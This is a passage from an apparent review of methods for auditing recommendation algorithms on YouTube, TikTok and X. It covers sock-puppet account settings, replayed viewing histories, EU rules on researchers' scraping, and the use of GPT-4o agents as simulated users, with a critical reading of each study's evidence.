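| Watching 25% or 10% | 14.11, 13.59 | −0.85 (−2.10 to 0.43) | No effect found | No effect found |
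| Clicking or loading the link | 7.62, 6.93 | 0.02 (−0.59 to 0.64) | No effect found | No effect found |
| First or last suggestion | 8.33, 7.47 | 0.16 (−0.65 to 0.98) | No effect found | Significant |
| First or tenth step | 13.73, 5.97 | 5.86 (5.04 to 6.67) | Significant | Significant |

The logged-in users' recommendations averaged 1.48 million more views than those of users with cookies only. But trees with identical settings differed by almost as much, so the effect of logging in was only 0.05 million views.

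The figures also show why the crawls had to be synchronised. Two groups of users watched 50% of each video. Recommendations averaged 7.84 million views for the group compared with users who watched 100%, and 12.13 million for the group compared with users who watched 25%. This gap of more than 4 million views between groups with the same settings is larger than every effect in the table except that of depth.

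#### The starting video and the training history

Chandio and colleagues conclude that the starting video matters much more than the training history, and that one recent video can outweigh many earlier ones. On average, changing the starting video had an effect of 2.19 million views, compared with 1.33 million for changing all 32 training videos. This order does not hold for every pair, since the training history had a larger effect with a niche start (1.82 million) than the starting video had after mainstream training (1.51 million).

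The comparison also favours the starting video, because the researchers deliberately chose starting videos on different subjects, while the two training sets covered the same subjects. Some of the difference in content therefore comes from the choice of videos. With only one starting video of each kind, the result may also partly reflect those two particular videos.

Chandio and colleagues call the pattern a "recency bias", but it does not necessarily mean that YouTube gives more weight to recent viewing. Watch-next suggestions also depend on the video on screen, so the pattern could arise even if YouTube ignored the history. The finding is still a useful warning to auditors, because even a carefully trained account may produce results that depend largely on the video where the measurement starts.

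Depth had the largest effect. Between the first step and the tenth, the average number of views fell by more than half, and channel diversity fell from 4.59 to 3.12 bits, roughly equivalent to going from 24 equally common channels to nine. The growing history may have caused some of this narrowing, but so may the links between videos, as in the crawls by Roth and colleagues. Separating the two would have required opening the same videos in browsers with no history.

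#### Which savings are safe

To save resources, Chandio and colleagues recommend that auditors use a browser that keeps YouTube's cookies instead of buying accounts, which cost the researchers $8 a month each. They also recommend watching only part of each video, and loading a recommended video's address instead of making the script click on it. None of these changes had a significant effect on views, channels or content.

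The evidence is weaker than the recommendation suggests, because most of these comparisons used only four trees per setting. For logging in, the interval runs from −0.90 to 0.99 million views. With the same kind of starting video, replacing the whole training history had an effect of 0.84 million views, which lies inside that interval. The test therefore could not rule out that logging in matters as much as the training history. The researchers also tested logging in only with mainstream videos.

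The evidence on watch time is also limited, because the researchers compared neighbouring levels but never compared 100% with 10% directly. They suggest that YouTube may count a video once someone has watched it for about 30 seconds, which would explain why 10% was enough. Ten per cent of a five-minute video is 30 seconds, but 10% of a one-minute video is only six, so the result may not apply to short videos. Boeker and Urman's results for TikTok are another reason not to assume that watching 10% is enough on other platforms.

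Clearing the history did have a significant effect. Accounts that deleted their history after training received more popular videos, on different subjects, than accounts that kept it. This supports the practice of Srba and colleagues, who reused accounts after deleting their histories. But the comparison was with trained accounts, not new ones, so it shows only that deletion removes some of the training's influence. Chandio and colleagues explicitly do not claim that a cleared account is equivalent to a new one. An auditor who reuses accounts should include some new ones as a check.

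They also report no significant difference between following the first suggestion and following the last. For content, however, the interval runs from −0.08 to −0.03, which is significant by their own test. Auditors who care about the subjects of the recommended videos should therefore report which suggestions their script chose.

Chandio and colleagues suspect that differences in settings explain some contradictions between audits, such as two that found opposite political leanings in YouTube's recommendations. The two audits differed in their handling of accounts, the share of each video watched and the starting videos. Given the evidence in the table, the starting videos are a more likely explanation than the watch time.

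### Two studies that fit neither label

*FilterTube*, by Sotic, Da Rosa and colleagues, describes a four-day project in January 2021 in which students and researchers tested whether YouTube's search results depend on political viewing. Each participant opened a clean browser and watched six videos from either conservative or progressive channels. They all then searched for "American Elections", "Coronavirus" and "New Year" while a browser extension recorded the results. Technical problems left about nine participants in each group.

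The browsers had a political history, as they would in a personalised scrape, but people operated them by hand. The write-up mentions both "user accounts" and a "clean browser" but does not state whether anyone logged in. A reader could not tell from the term "scraping" or "sock puppet" what information YouTube could have about these visitors.

For the election search, conservative browsers received more right-leaning channels and more YouTube-only channels. Progressive browsers received more left-leaning channels and mostly mainstream media. Most of the YouTube-only videos came from channels that the conservative group had already watched. For "Coronavirus", mainstream media dominated the top results for both groups.

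Earlier searches also affected later ones. Election videos appeared in the results for "Coronavirus", and coronavirus videos appeared in the results for "New Year". This is the carry-over effect that Hannak and colleagues had found on Google. "New Year" was supposed to be a neutral control, but each browser already had a history of six videos and two searches.

The conservative group also scrolled further, and Sotic and colleagues found that results lower on the page reflected the viewing history more strongly. Some of the difference between the groups in the analysis of all results may therefore have come from scrolling rather than politics. The researchers concluded that their results were not enough to prove that filter bubbles exist on YouTube.

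*Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026), an audit in Kyrgyzstan, used the term "sock puppet" for browsers with no history. It investigated parents' fears that YouTube steers Kyrgyz children towards Russian. The automated Firefox browsers ran on machines in Kyrgyzstan and listed Kyrgyz as the preferred language. The researchers used each browser once, so nothing could carry over between trials.

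In the first experiment, each browser opened YouTube's homepage and recorded the top six videos. The researchers did this 232 times in Bishkek, the capital, and 232 times in Kochkor, a village in a region where only 0.06% of people are native Russian speakers. In Bishkek, Russian and Kyrgyz videos were about equally common. In Kochkor, Russian videos were slightly more common than Kyrgyz ones, but the difference was not quite significant. Neither language's share differed significantly between the two places.

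The second experiment tested search. Some terms, such as the names for Minecraft and Harry Potter, are spelled the same in Russian and Kyrgyz. For these, the odds that a result was in Russian were 4.81 times the odds that it was in Kyrgyz, even though the browser was in Bishkek and set to Kyrgyz.

Both experiments were effectively non-personalised scrapes, though they weren't called that. They support a claim about what YouTube shows a new visitor in Kyrgyzstan whose browser language is set to Kyrgyz. The researchers needed the local language and location because results from a browser in California would not have supported that claim.

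In their third experiment, Escher and colleagues used the same software to build profiles, still without Google accounts. Each browser played ten videos for children or for adults, in either Kyrgyz or Russian, for about five minutes each, then moved around YouTube at random for eight steps. Browsers that had played Kyrgyz videos for adults kept receiving mostly Kyrgyz recommendations. Those that had played Kyrgyz children's videos also received mostly Kyrgyz recommendations at first, but by the eighth step, English videos and videos without words each outnumbered Kyrgyz ones.

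The random browsing may have contributed to this decline. Each time the browser opened an English cartoon, it added that cartoon to its history and to the context for the next suggestions. A child who wanted Kyrgyz cartoons might have chosen differently. But random browsing does not always lead away from Kyrgyz, since the adult profiles stayed with it.

Escher and colleagues also report that the browsers with a history of Kyrgyz children's videos received fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than browsers with no history. This comparison is loose because the browsers with no history recorded only homepage recommendations, while the others also recorded suggestions beside videos.

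### Reporting the settings

A single label would hide most of the differences between these studies. Stravato Emes (2026) warns in *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* that small variations in account parameters, session length or the content used to build a profile can lead researchers to materially different conclusions. Chandio and colleagues advise auditors on any platform to describe their configurations in detail.

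Whatever they call their design, auditors could report seven settings: login, cookies, history, location, language, actions and resets. The table shows these settings for five set-ups.

| Setting | Escher and colleagues, homepage | Escher and colleagues, browsing | Sotic and colleagues | Chandio and colleagues, cookies only | Boeker and Urman, active account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | No | No | Not stated | No | Yes |
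| Cookies | Empty at the start | Kept during the trial | Empty at the start, then kept | Kept throughout | New browser session for each run |
| History at the start of measurement | None | Ten videos | Six videos | 32 videos | Earlier runs of the same account |
| Location | Bishkek or Kochkor | Bishkek | Not stated | One location, not named | Fixed for most accounts |
| Language | Kyrgyz | Kyrgyz | Not stated | Not stated | English in most experiments |
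| Actions during measurement | Open the homepage | Eight random steps | Three searches, with uneven scrolling | Open a starting video, follow ten recommendations | Scroll, and like, follow or watch longer |
| Resets | New browser for each trial | New browser for each trial | None between searches | New browser profile for each route | Cookies cleared between runs, account history kept |

Boeker and Urman began each run with a clean browser session, but once the script logged in, the session was linked to the account's history. An auditor who reported only that the browser was clean would mislead readers.

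A study's settings also determine which effects it can separate. Escher and colleagues' homepage trials in Bishkek and Kochkor differed only in location, so comparing them can isolate the effect of location. Their homepage and browsing trials differed in both history and actions, so a difference in results could come from either.

### Detection and the right to scrape

Even a full list of settings leaves out how the platform classifies the visitor. Platforms try to detect automated browsers, and may block them, ask for extra verification or show them different content. An auditor usually can't tell when a platform has shown different content.

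If a platform treats all automated browsers alike, a comparison between two of them can still reveal the effect of a history, but both may receive a different amount of harmful content than a person would. Chandio and colleagues' comparison of clicking links with loading them doesn't resolve this, because software operated the browser in both groups. Detection can also distort the comparison itself if the platform blocks the more active accounts more often. Auditors should therefore report how many accounts and runs they lost in each group.

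Platforms can also forbid scraping in their terms of service. According to Boeker and Urman, TikTok's terms prohibited scraping for commercial purposes, which they took not to cover academic audits. X banned scraping more broadly, and its ban was part of the European Commission's first decision that a platform had broken the Digital Services Act. In that decision, on 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers' access to data.

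Article 40(12) of the Act requires very large platforms to give eligible researchers access to data publicly accessible in their interface. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) analyses the text of the decision, in which the Commission found that a contractual ban on collecting such data independently, for example by scraping, directly contradicts the article. Researchers do not have to belong to an institution or live in the EU, but they must be independent of commercial interests, protect the data, and use it only for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU.

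Researchers also do not need X's permission in advance, because waiting for it could cause the "undue delay" that the article forbids. This matters because X had approved only 4.7% of applications for data access as of May 2024. But if a researcher scrapes without asking, X may still detect and block the program. Marsh and Seiling explain that the researcher would then have to show X that they are eligible before continuing.

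In July 2026, the European Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act. According to *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will change its terms so that they no longer prohibit eligible researchers from scraping public data. X has six months to carry out the plan, and an independent audit will follow. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, considered the plan insufficient as a whole.

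In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) point out that removing a prohibition does not create a right to scrape. X has not promised to stop using technical measures against researchers' programs. The law doesn't define "publicly accessible", so a platform might argue that anything behind a login is not public.

That question matters most for personalised scraping. A public post on X may be visible to anyone, but an account's For You timeline is visible only to whoever is logged in to it. Bekavac and Palmieri argue that the term should cover everything a platform actively recommends to users, including the accompanying data it sends to their devices. If regulators adopt a narrower definition, the decision would protect collecting public posts much more clearly than using sock puppets to study recommendations.

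X and its owner, Elon Musk, have asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision, and in September 2026 the United States applied to intervene on their side. In *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the US Department of Justice objects mainly to the Commission's reach over American companies and to its treating Musk as personally liable. The department does not dispute the Commission's view of scraping, but if the court annuls the whole decision, researchers could no longer rely on that view.

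## Experiments that hold behaviour or history fixed

Even an auditor who reports every setting can misread a difference between two accounts' feeds if the accounts differ in both displayed identity and behaviour. Suppose one account displays an age of 25 and likes left-wing posts, while another displays an age of 60 and likes right-wing posts. Toxic posts make up 5% of the younger account's feed and 15% of the older one's. The platform may have responded to the ages, the likes, or both. The auditor then adds an account that displays an age of 60 but behaves like the younger account, and 6% of its feed is toxic. With behaviour held fixed in this way, raising the displayed age adds one percentage point to the toxic share, and switching to the older account's behaviour then adds the other nine.

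This comparison is rarely possible with real users, because people of different ages, genders and places tend to have different habits. Scripted sock puppets often have the same problem, since researchers tend to define a type of user by what its account does. Researchers have got around this by giving several accounts the same history and then making them behave differently, or by giving several accounts the same rules of behaviour and changing only what the accounts display.

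### Replaying real viewers' histories

In the version of their YouTube study published in 2024, Hosseinmardi and colleagues copied viewing histories from real people. The company Nielsen had recorded the desktop browsing of a panel of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022. Of these, 4,583 had watched at least 140 YouTube videos, and the researchers cut their records into 24,871 histories of 120 consecutive videos.

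The researchers gave each video the partisan score of its channel. Higher scores are further to the right, and the scores have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.08. Videos within one standard deviation of zero counted as centrist, and those more than two standard deviations to the right counted as far-right. The researchers then grouped the histories by the politics of their first 60 videos only. Using the later videos as well would have selected people who were already known to keep watching partisan content.

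About two thirds of the histories were centrist, and only 1.12% were mostly far-right. The researchers oversampled the far-right group, taking 93 of its histories and 32 centrist ones. They call these 125 histories "focal users", but some may belong to the same person because the available far-right histories came from only 90 people.

For each focal user, four logged-in bots watched the same first 60 videos. For the next 60, they followed different rules:

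- The control bot continued along the real user's path.
- The "up next" bot always took the top suggestion in the sidebar, which is the watch-next list.
- The "random sidebar" bot took one of the top 30 sidebar suggestions at random.
- The "random homepage" bot took one of the top 15 homepage recommendations at random.

The researchers repeated this 2.61 times per focal user on average, which gave 1,304 trajectories of 120 videos. To fit months of viewing into two or three days, the bots watched each video for half as long as the real user had and halved the pauses between videos.

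The outcome is the partisan score of the control bot's videos minus that of the videos on a recommendation-following bot's path. A positive number means the recommendations led to less right-leaning content than the user's own choices did. Hosseinmardi and colleagues call this difference the user's "preference".

| Rule | Estimated gap | Interval | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up next | 0.029 | 0.027 to 0.032 | 0.36 |
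| Random sidebar | 0.016 | 0.013 to 0.019 | 0.20 |
| Random homepage | 0.047 | 0.045 to 0.050 | 0.59 |

These estimates are the constant terms of regressions that also include the number of centrist, right-wing and far-right videos among the first 60, rather than simple averages. Each additional far-right video widened the gap by about 0.003 for the sidebar rules and 0.002 for the homepage. Ten more far-right videos therefore add about as much to the "up next" gap as the constant term. For centrist users, the paths hardly differed.

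The gap did not measurably grow or shrink over successive videos, which counts against the idea that each recommendation leads somewhere more extreme than the last. However, the paper reports the change per video as 0.000, and rounding could hide a slow drift. A change of 0.0004 per video would round to 0.000 but add up to 0.024 over 60 videos.

Several further tests gave similar results. Recommendations also moderated the viewing of far-left users, and subscribing the bots to the three channels that the heaviest far-right viewers visited most made little difference. Bursts of far-right viewing predict more partisan viewing later, and the researchers tested whether this is because YouTube overreacts to them. They looked at users who had watched several far-right videos among the last six before the bots separated. The gap between the user's path and the recommendations was wider after longer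 bursts, so the later partisan viewing did not come from following recommendations alone.

### Whether recommendations moderate viewing

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects individual preferences and that recommendations play, "if anything, a moderating role". Their data firmly support the narrower claim that if a heavy far-right viewer had let YouTube choose every video after the first 60, the next 60 would have been less partisan, on average, than the ones the viewer actually watched.

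The broader conclusion requires the control path to reflect what users want independently of recommendations. But the real users chose those videos while seeing recommendations on YouTube's homepage and sidebar. Suppose a user would watch 10 partisan videos out of 60 without recommendations, but watches 30 with them because the user picks the most partisan suggestions. A bot that picks suggestions at random watches 18. The experiment would find that recommendations reduce partisan viewing by 12 videos, although removing them would reduce this user's partisan viewing by 20.

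The example works because people choose among recommendations, while the bots took the top one or a random one. Recommendations from before the experiment may also have changed what users want. Hosseinmardi and colleagues counter with panel studies in which people's viewing of radical videos did not increase over time, on average, and closely matched what they read elsewhere on the web. These findings make it unlikely that YouTube's recommendations created most of the demand for radical videos, but the recommendations may still have helped some users satisfy it.

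The study also compares recommendations with the user's own path rather than with neutral output, so a far-right viewer's recommendations can be much more partisan than a newcomer's and still count as moderating. This largely reconciles the study with audits in which a partisan or conspiracist history brings more recommendations of the same kind. Both patterns appear in its data. Sidebar suggestions stayed almost as partisan as before when bots continued with a far-right history, and became neutral when bots switched to a centrist one.

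The studies also used different rules for clicking, neither of which describes how most people click. Schellingerhout and colleagues' accounts always picked the recommendation most likely to be a conspiracy video, as a committed viewer might. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' bots ignored the content of the suggestions.

The design has other limits. The bots ran in early 2023, so the control bot watched videos that a real user had chosen months earlier, while the other bots received current recommendations. The panel covered only desktop computers, and the study can't show how YouTube behaved before it changed its recommendations in 2019. About 20% of the videos had no partisan score, and the main analysis left them out. Cooking channels and centrist news channels may both score near zero, so part of the "moderation" may be a move from politics to entertainment.

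### How long an old interest lasts

In a second experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured how quickly YouTube stops responding to an old interest. Each bot watched 30 or 120 videos from one of 44 far-right histories, then switched to a centrist user's history. With repeats, this produced 233 trajectories and 45,435 watched videos.

After the bots with the short history switched, their sidebar suggestions became indistinguishable from a centrist user's within about 30 videos, and far-right videos disappeared from them after 30 to 40. Bots with the longer history recovered at the same rate. Part of the drop in partisanship probably came from the video on screen, which changed as soon as the bots switched. But if only that video mattered, the suggestions should have become neutral at once.

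Homepage recommendations started out less partisan and also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but a small share of far-right videos remained until the end of the 90-video test. A longer far-right history slowed the decline. Schellingerhout and colleagues ended their reversal test after 15 videos, about half the number it took for the average to become neutral here.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (*When 'For You' Isn't For You*, 2026) found a way to copy a TikTok watch history without making each account watch the videos. They ran the phone app on simulated Android devices and recorded the messages it sends to TikTok about what a user has watched and skipped. They then altered these messages to appear to come from a new account and resent them.

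To check that this works, they copied the history of an account that had watched cooking videos to four new accounts. They then requested the next 200 videos for each account without playing any, so that the check would not change the feeds. The share of cooking videos did not differ significantly between the copies and the original, and was much higher than in three accounts with no history.

The researchers used the copies to test what a user can do about unwanted videos. Among copies of another cooking account, cooking made up 30.5% of the videos shown to those that kept watching cooking videos, 16% for those that skipped them, and 4.75% for those that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure was not significantly different from that of accounts with no cooking history. The researchers then ran five experiments each on cooking, fitness and sports betting. In 10 of the 15 experiments,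 the "Not Interested" button, which users can reach only through the share menu or by pressing on the video, reduced videos on the topic significantly more than skipping did.

After a phase of 200 videos in which they skipped the topic, some copies started watching it again. In all five cooking runs, four of the fitness runs and two of the betting runs, they received significantly more of it than copies that kept skipping. Kaplan and colleagues call this a "relapse", but any account that starts watching cooking videos will probably get more of them, so the result does not show that the old interest still affected TikTok's recommendations. To test for that, the researchers would have needed to compare these copies with accounts that had no earlier interest in cooking and began watching at the same moment. Their tests also treat every video as an independent observation, although one video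 in a feed influences the next, so the differences are less certain than the tests indicate.

### Fixed behaviour with a different identity

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, kept the rules of behaviour fixed instead of the history. They wanted to know how X responds to who a user appears to be. They call the quantity they measure the policy-conditional signal response:

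Δ_π(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π].

Here π is the "policy", meaning the rule by which an account reacts to posts. S stands for the signals the platform can see, such as a displayed age, and s₁ and s₀ are two values of it, such as 60 and 25. Y is an outcome, such as the share of toxic posts in the feed, and E is its average over many runs. In the example at the start of this section, the response is 6% − 5%, or one percentage point. An ordinary comparison of two profiles gives

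E[Y | S = s₁, π₁] − E[Y | S = s₀, π₀],

which was 15% − 5%, or ten points. This is a valid description of how the two feeds differ, but it combines the effect of age with the effect of behaviour.

Accounts that follow the same rule can still act differently if they see different posts. If X shows more toxic posts to accounts that display an older age, those accounts have more toxic posts to react to, and their reactions influence what X shows them next. The measure includes this feedback. In the replay experiment on YouTube, by contrast, all four bots had watched the same videos until they separated.

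The researchers wrote 14 personas using US census data and a classification of American voters by the Pew Research Center. One was a Hispanic man from Nevada, aged 30 to 49, with a high-school education and the politics of a "Faith and Flag Conservative", Pew's term for a very religious and conservative group. They used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, given a fixed description of each persona, to choose whether to like each post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

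The plan was to create 80 accounts for each persona, in four groups of 20, for a total of 1,120. For the man from Nevada, one group displayed his own details. Each of the other three groups changed one detail, using an internet address in Texas, a birth date that made him at least 65, or a woman's name. In all four groups, GPT-4o still received the description of the original man. X's verification checks stopped many accounts at registration, so only 826 ran, for an average of 13 days.

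From the US presidential election on 5 November 2024 until 28 November, each account was scheduled to open X eight times a day for about ten minutes each time. Half the sessions used the algorithmic For You feed and half used the Following feed, which was then chronological.

### X's algorithmic and chronological feeds

Because every account used both feeds, Morosini and colleagues could compare them for the same users. They calculated an amplification ratio for each kind of post:

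A = (share in the For You feed ÷ share in the Following feed − 1) × 100%.

A ratio of 0% means a kind of post is equally common in both feeds, and +100% means it is twice as common in For You. The table gives results for all accounts and for personas on each side of politics. "Polarising" posts set social groups against each other in moral terms, and "high-reach" authors have more followers than the median author in the sample. Results marked "n.s." are not statistically significant.

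| Kind of post | Share of Following feed | All personas | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (n.s.) | −1.4% (n.s.) | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% (n.s.) |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| High-reach author | 64.5% | +3.4% (n.s.) | −11.0% | +38.4% |

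A large percentage increase can be a small change in what a user sees if the starting share is low. Toxic posts rose by 39%, but only from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%. Political posts rose by 14%, from 38% to about 43%, which is a much larger change.

For You contained more right-leaning posts for both left- and right-leaning personas, by almost the same proportion, so Morosini and colleagues attribute this to a general tilt in the feed rather than to X matching posts to users' politics. Left-leaning posts were less common in For You for right-leaning personas, but not for left-leaning ones. These comparisons between the two sides cover few types of user, since there were only eight left-leaning and six right-leaning personas.

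#### What the ratio compares

The feeds differ in which posts they include as well as in ranking. For You includes posts from accounts that the user does not follow, and *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) puts the share from followed accounts at 20%. The ratio therefore measures the effect of switching feeds, and can't show whether X promotes right-leaning posts through its ranking or through its choice of posts from accounts the user does not follow.

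*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) came closer to isolating the effect of ranking. It measured how much Twitter (now X) amplified accounts that real users already followed. For users on the far left, Twitter amplified messages from far-left accounts by 21.8%. The left-leaning personas on X saw no such increase in left-leaning posts. X may have changed between the two studies, or the posts it adds from accounts a user doesn't follow may have offset the effect.

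X also influenced the chronological Following feed, because GPT-4o had chosen which accounts to follow from X's page of suggested accounts before the experiment. The agents followed only 13 more authors after that, so the feed consisted of posts from accounts that X had proposed rather than accounts people had found for themselves.

Using both feeds could also have made them more alike, if reactions in one influenced the other. To check this, Morosini and colleagues recalculated the ratios for each account's first day, first week, first two weeks and full period. For polarising posts, the ratio fell from 48.4% on the first day to 32.8% over the first week and then barely changed. They take the later stability as evidence against such spillovers, but this evidence is weak. Each period includes the earlier ones, and half of the accounts ran for 12 days or less, so the figures for two weeks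 and for the full period come from almost the same data.

#### Experiments with real users

Research on real users partly supports this. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked Twitter users how each post made them feel about their own political side and the other. Posts the algorithm selected made them feel better about their own side and worse about the other than posts from the chronological timeline did.

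A 2023 field experiment on X by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also found that the algorithm promotes conservative content and demotes posts by traditional news media. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* puts the number of participants at 4,965 active US users. The researchers randomly assigned them to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. According to the summary in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more active and moved towards conservative positions. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect, and neither switch changed party loyalty or hostility between the parties.

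The researchers attribute this asymmetry partly to the accounts that people followed. The algorithmic feed led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching to the chronological feed. A chronological feed can therefore preserve the effect of earlier recommendations, and an auditor who treats it as a record of the user's free choices would underestimate the algorithm's effect. The same may be true of the YouTube histories that Hosseinmardi and colleagues replayed, although this evidence comes from a different platform.

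The comparison has also become harder to repeat. NDTV reports that X now uses Grok, its owner's AI model, to rank the Following feed as well. Users can still choose chronological order, so anyone repeating the comparison would have to select it.

### Displayed age, gender and location

To measure the response to identity, Morosini and colleagues took each kind of post's share of the For You feed and subtracted its share of the Following feed. They call the difference "algorithmic lift". If 18% of an account's For You posts and 15% of its Following posts are right-leaning, the lift is three percentage points. They then tested whether the lift changed with an account's displayed age, gender or location.

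Averaged over all personas, the displayed signals hardly changed the lift of posts. Two of the 18 estimates, which covered three signals and six kinds of post, were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. Displaying an older age raised the lift of toxic posts by 0.80 points, and displaying a more urban location lowered the lift of polarising posts by 1.60 points. Neither result remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Some moderate effects remain possible. For example, the interval for the effect of a more urban location on political posts runs from −3.86 to 0.46 points.

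An average effect near zero can hide individual effects that cancel out. If an older age adds three points for one persona and removes three for another, the average is zero although X responded to age both times. The researchers therefore estimated a separate effect for each combination of persona, signal and kind of post, 252 in all. Of these, 26 were significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance. For every kind of post, a joint test rejected the hypothesis that all the effects were zero. The variation was greatest for left-leaning posts, where seven effects were significant even though no average effect was.

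This is reasonable evidence that X responds to at least some of these signals, but weak evidence about how it treats any particular group, because each combination of persona and condition had only about 15 accounts after the failed registrations. Morosini and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory.

Effects in opposite directions could still reflect a consistent response to gender, because the gender condition gave some male personas a woman's name and some female personas a man's. If X showed more political posts to all men, the effect would be positive for some personas and negative for others. However, the averages accounted for the direction of each name change and still showed no effect of gender.

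For one persona, both the original and the changed location were in California. The researchers chose IP addresses by state, so the location visible to X may not have changed. Any location effect for that persona would be a rough measure of noise.

The design also tests signals of attributes rather than the attributes. X asks for a birth date, but it would have to infer gender from the displayed name and location from the IP address. If a platform recognised the gender of only half the accounts, treated men and women in that half differently by two points, and treated the rest alike, the measured effect would be one point. The lack of an average gender effect therefore does not show that X treats men and women alike once it knows their gender. All the accounts were new, and a platform may rely more on a profile when it has little behaviour to use.

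The choice of followed accounts is another difficulty. If X suggested different accounts to follow depending on the displayed age, the Following feed would also differ between the conditions. The lift could then change even if X filled the For You feed in the same way.

#### Minors and adults on TikTok

*The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to a legal question. The Digital Services Act forbids platforms from showing minors advertising based on profiling, but its definition of advertising covers only content that someone pays the platform to promote. It leaves out promotion by influencers whom a brand pays directly.

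In December 2025, the researchers ran pairs of TikTok accounts from German internet addresses for an hour a day over ten days. The accounts in each pair had the same gender and assigned interest, but one had a declared age of 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. As in the TikTok audit by Pecher and colleagues, the researchers used GPT-4.1 to identify videos that matched the interest, and the accounts engaged only with those. The researchers dropped the politics pair because their software classified its videos poorly, which left one pair each for beauty, fitness and gaming.

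They measured profiling as the share of an account's advertisements that matched its interest, minus the share of advertisements on that topic shown to accounts of the same age with other interests. If 60% of the advertisements shown to a minor interested in beauty were about beauty, compared with 20% for minors with other interests, the effect would be 40 percentage points.

Minors saw few formal advertisements, and these showed no sign of profiling. But other commercial videos, whether or not their creators had labelled them, did follow the minors' interests. This profiling was five to eight times as strong as that of formal advertisements shown to adults. TikTok thus appeared to comply with the ban while still recommending targeted commercial content to minors.

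Advertising of all kinds made up 5.1% of the videos for the minor interested in fitness and 22.8% for the paired adult. The gaming pair was similar, but the minor interested in beauty saw slightly more advertising than the adult. The audit used only one account for each age and interest, so it had no control pairs to show how much of these differences is noise.

The fitness pair also shows how identical rules can produce different histories. Both accounts used TikTok for an hour a day, but the adult received 2,341 videos averaging 14 seconds and the minor 876 averaging 36 seconds. By the last day, TikTok had data on the adult's reactions to almost three times as many videos. Any later difference between their feeds could come directly from the declared age or from these different histories.

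### How human the agents have to be

The agents on X did not behave much like ordinary users. Of the 243,259 posts they saw, they opened the replies to 57.1%, liked 5.8% and ignored 37.1%. Their instructions were to react to at least one post in five, so that X would have engagement data to learn from. But GPT-4o judged each post separately, with no record of earlier ones, so it could not keep track of how many it had reacted to, and the agents ended up reacting to 63% of posts.

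This matters most for the amplification ratios. A person may read a hostile post and move on, whereas an agent that opens the replies may prompt X to show it more posts like that. If the left-leaning personas often opened the replies to toxic posts, they may have caused part of the 80% increase. The ratio would still be accurate for these accounts, but it would overstate the increase for a less active left-leaning user.

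Morosini and colleagues argue that their comparison of identities does not require agents to behave like people. The agents only have to follow the same rule in every condition and behave realistically enough for X to personalise the feed. If GPT-4o replies to posts too often, it does so equally whether the account displays a man's name or a woman's, and subtracting one result from the other removes the bias. The agents reacted to almost the same share of posts in every condition, between 62.5% and 63.7%.

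That argument holds only if the bias adds the same amount to both results. It fails if X's response to a signal depends on how the account behaves, and the variation between personas suggests that it does. Suppose X shows more toxic posts to older users only if they open many replies. An audit whose agents constantly open replies would correctly estimate a large effect of age for those agents, but most older people would experience none.

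Agents modelled on particular people might reduce this problem. *PersonaAct* (2026) describes personalised agents that simulate users of short-video platforms for audits of filter bubbles, and its researchers collected recordings from consenting people. Such agents could also improve the replay experiment on YouTube. After copying a real user's history, an agent could choose recommendations as that user would, instead of taking the top one or a random one. Researchers would first have to show that the agent's choices match the user's real ones.

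## Checks against real users, simulations and repeated audits

Studies of real users can show how often people get feeds like those found with automated accounts, and what they choose from them, but researchers have less control.

### Real accounts with assigned clicks

In autumn 2020, Brown, Bisbee and colleagues combined real viewing histories with scripted clicks (*Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias*, 2022). They recruited 527 YouTube users and assigned each of them one of 25 starting videos at random. The participants then followed recommendations for 20 steps under a fixed rule, such as always clicking the third one, while a browser plug-in recorded what YouTube recommended at each step (Brookings, *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*).

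The researchers placed the videos on a scale from −2 (liberal) to 2 (conservative). They first scored videos shared on 1,230 political Reddit forums, assuming that members of a conservative forum mostly share conservative videos. They then trained a language model to predict the scores of other videos from their titles, tags and descriptions.

Conservatives received slightly more conservative recommendations than liberals, but the two groups' recommendations overlapped heavily. Everyone's recommendations moved moderately to the right as they clicked, and this effect was larger than the difference between the groups. The researchers could not tell whether YouTube's software favours conservative videos or YouTube has more of them.

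They also found 14 participants, about 3%, in what they called rabbit holes. These people's recommendations covered a narrow range and were more liberal or more conservative than 95% of all recommendations. This threshold is relative, so some recommendations would exceed it even on a platform with only moderate videos.

*Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the study, covers 1,639 users from the same autumn. It adds a condition in which participants clicked whatever interested them most. Republicans received somewhat more conservative recommendations than other participants when they chose for themselves, but not when they followed fixed rules.

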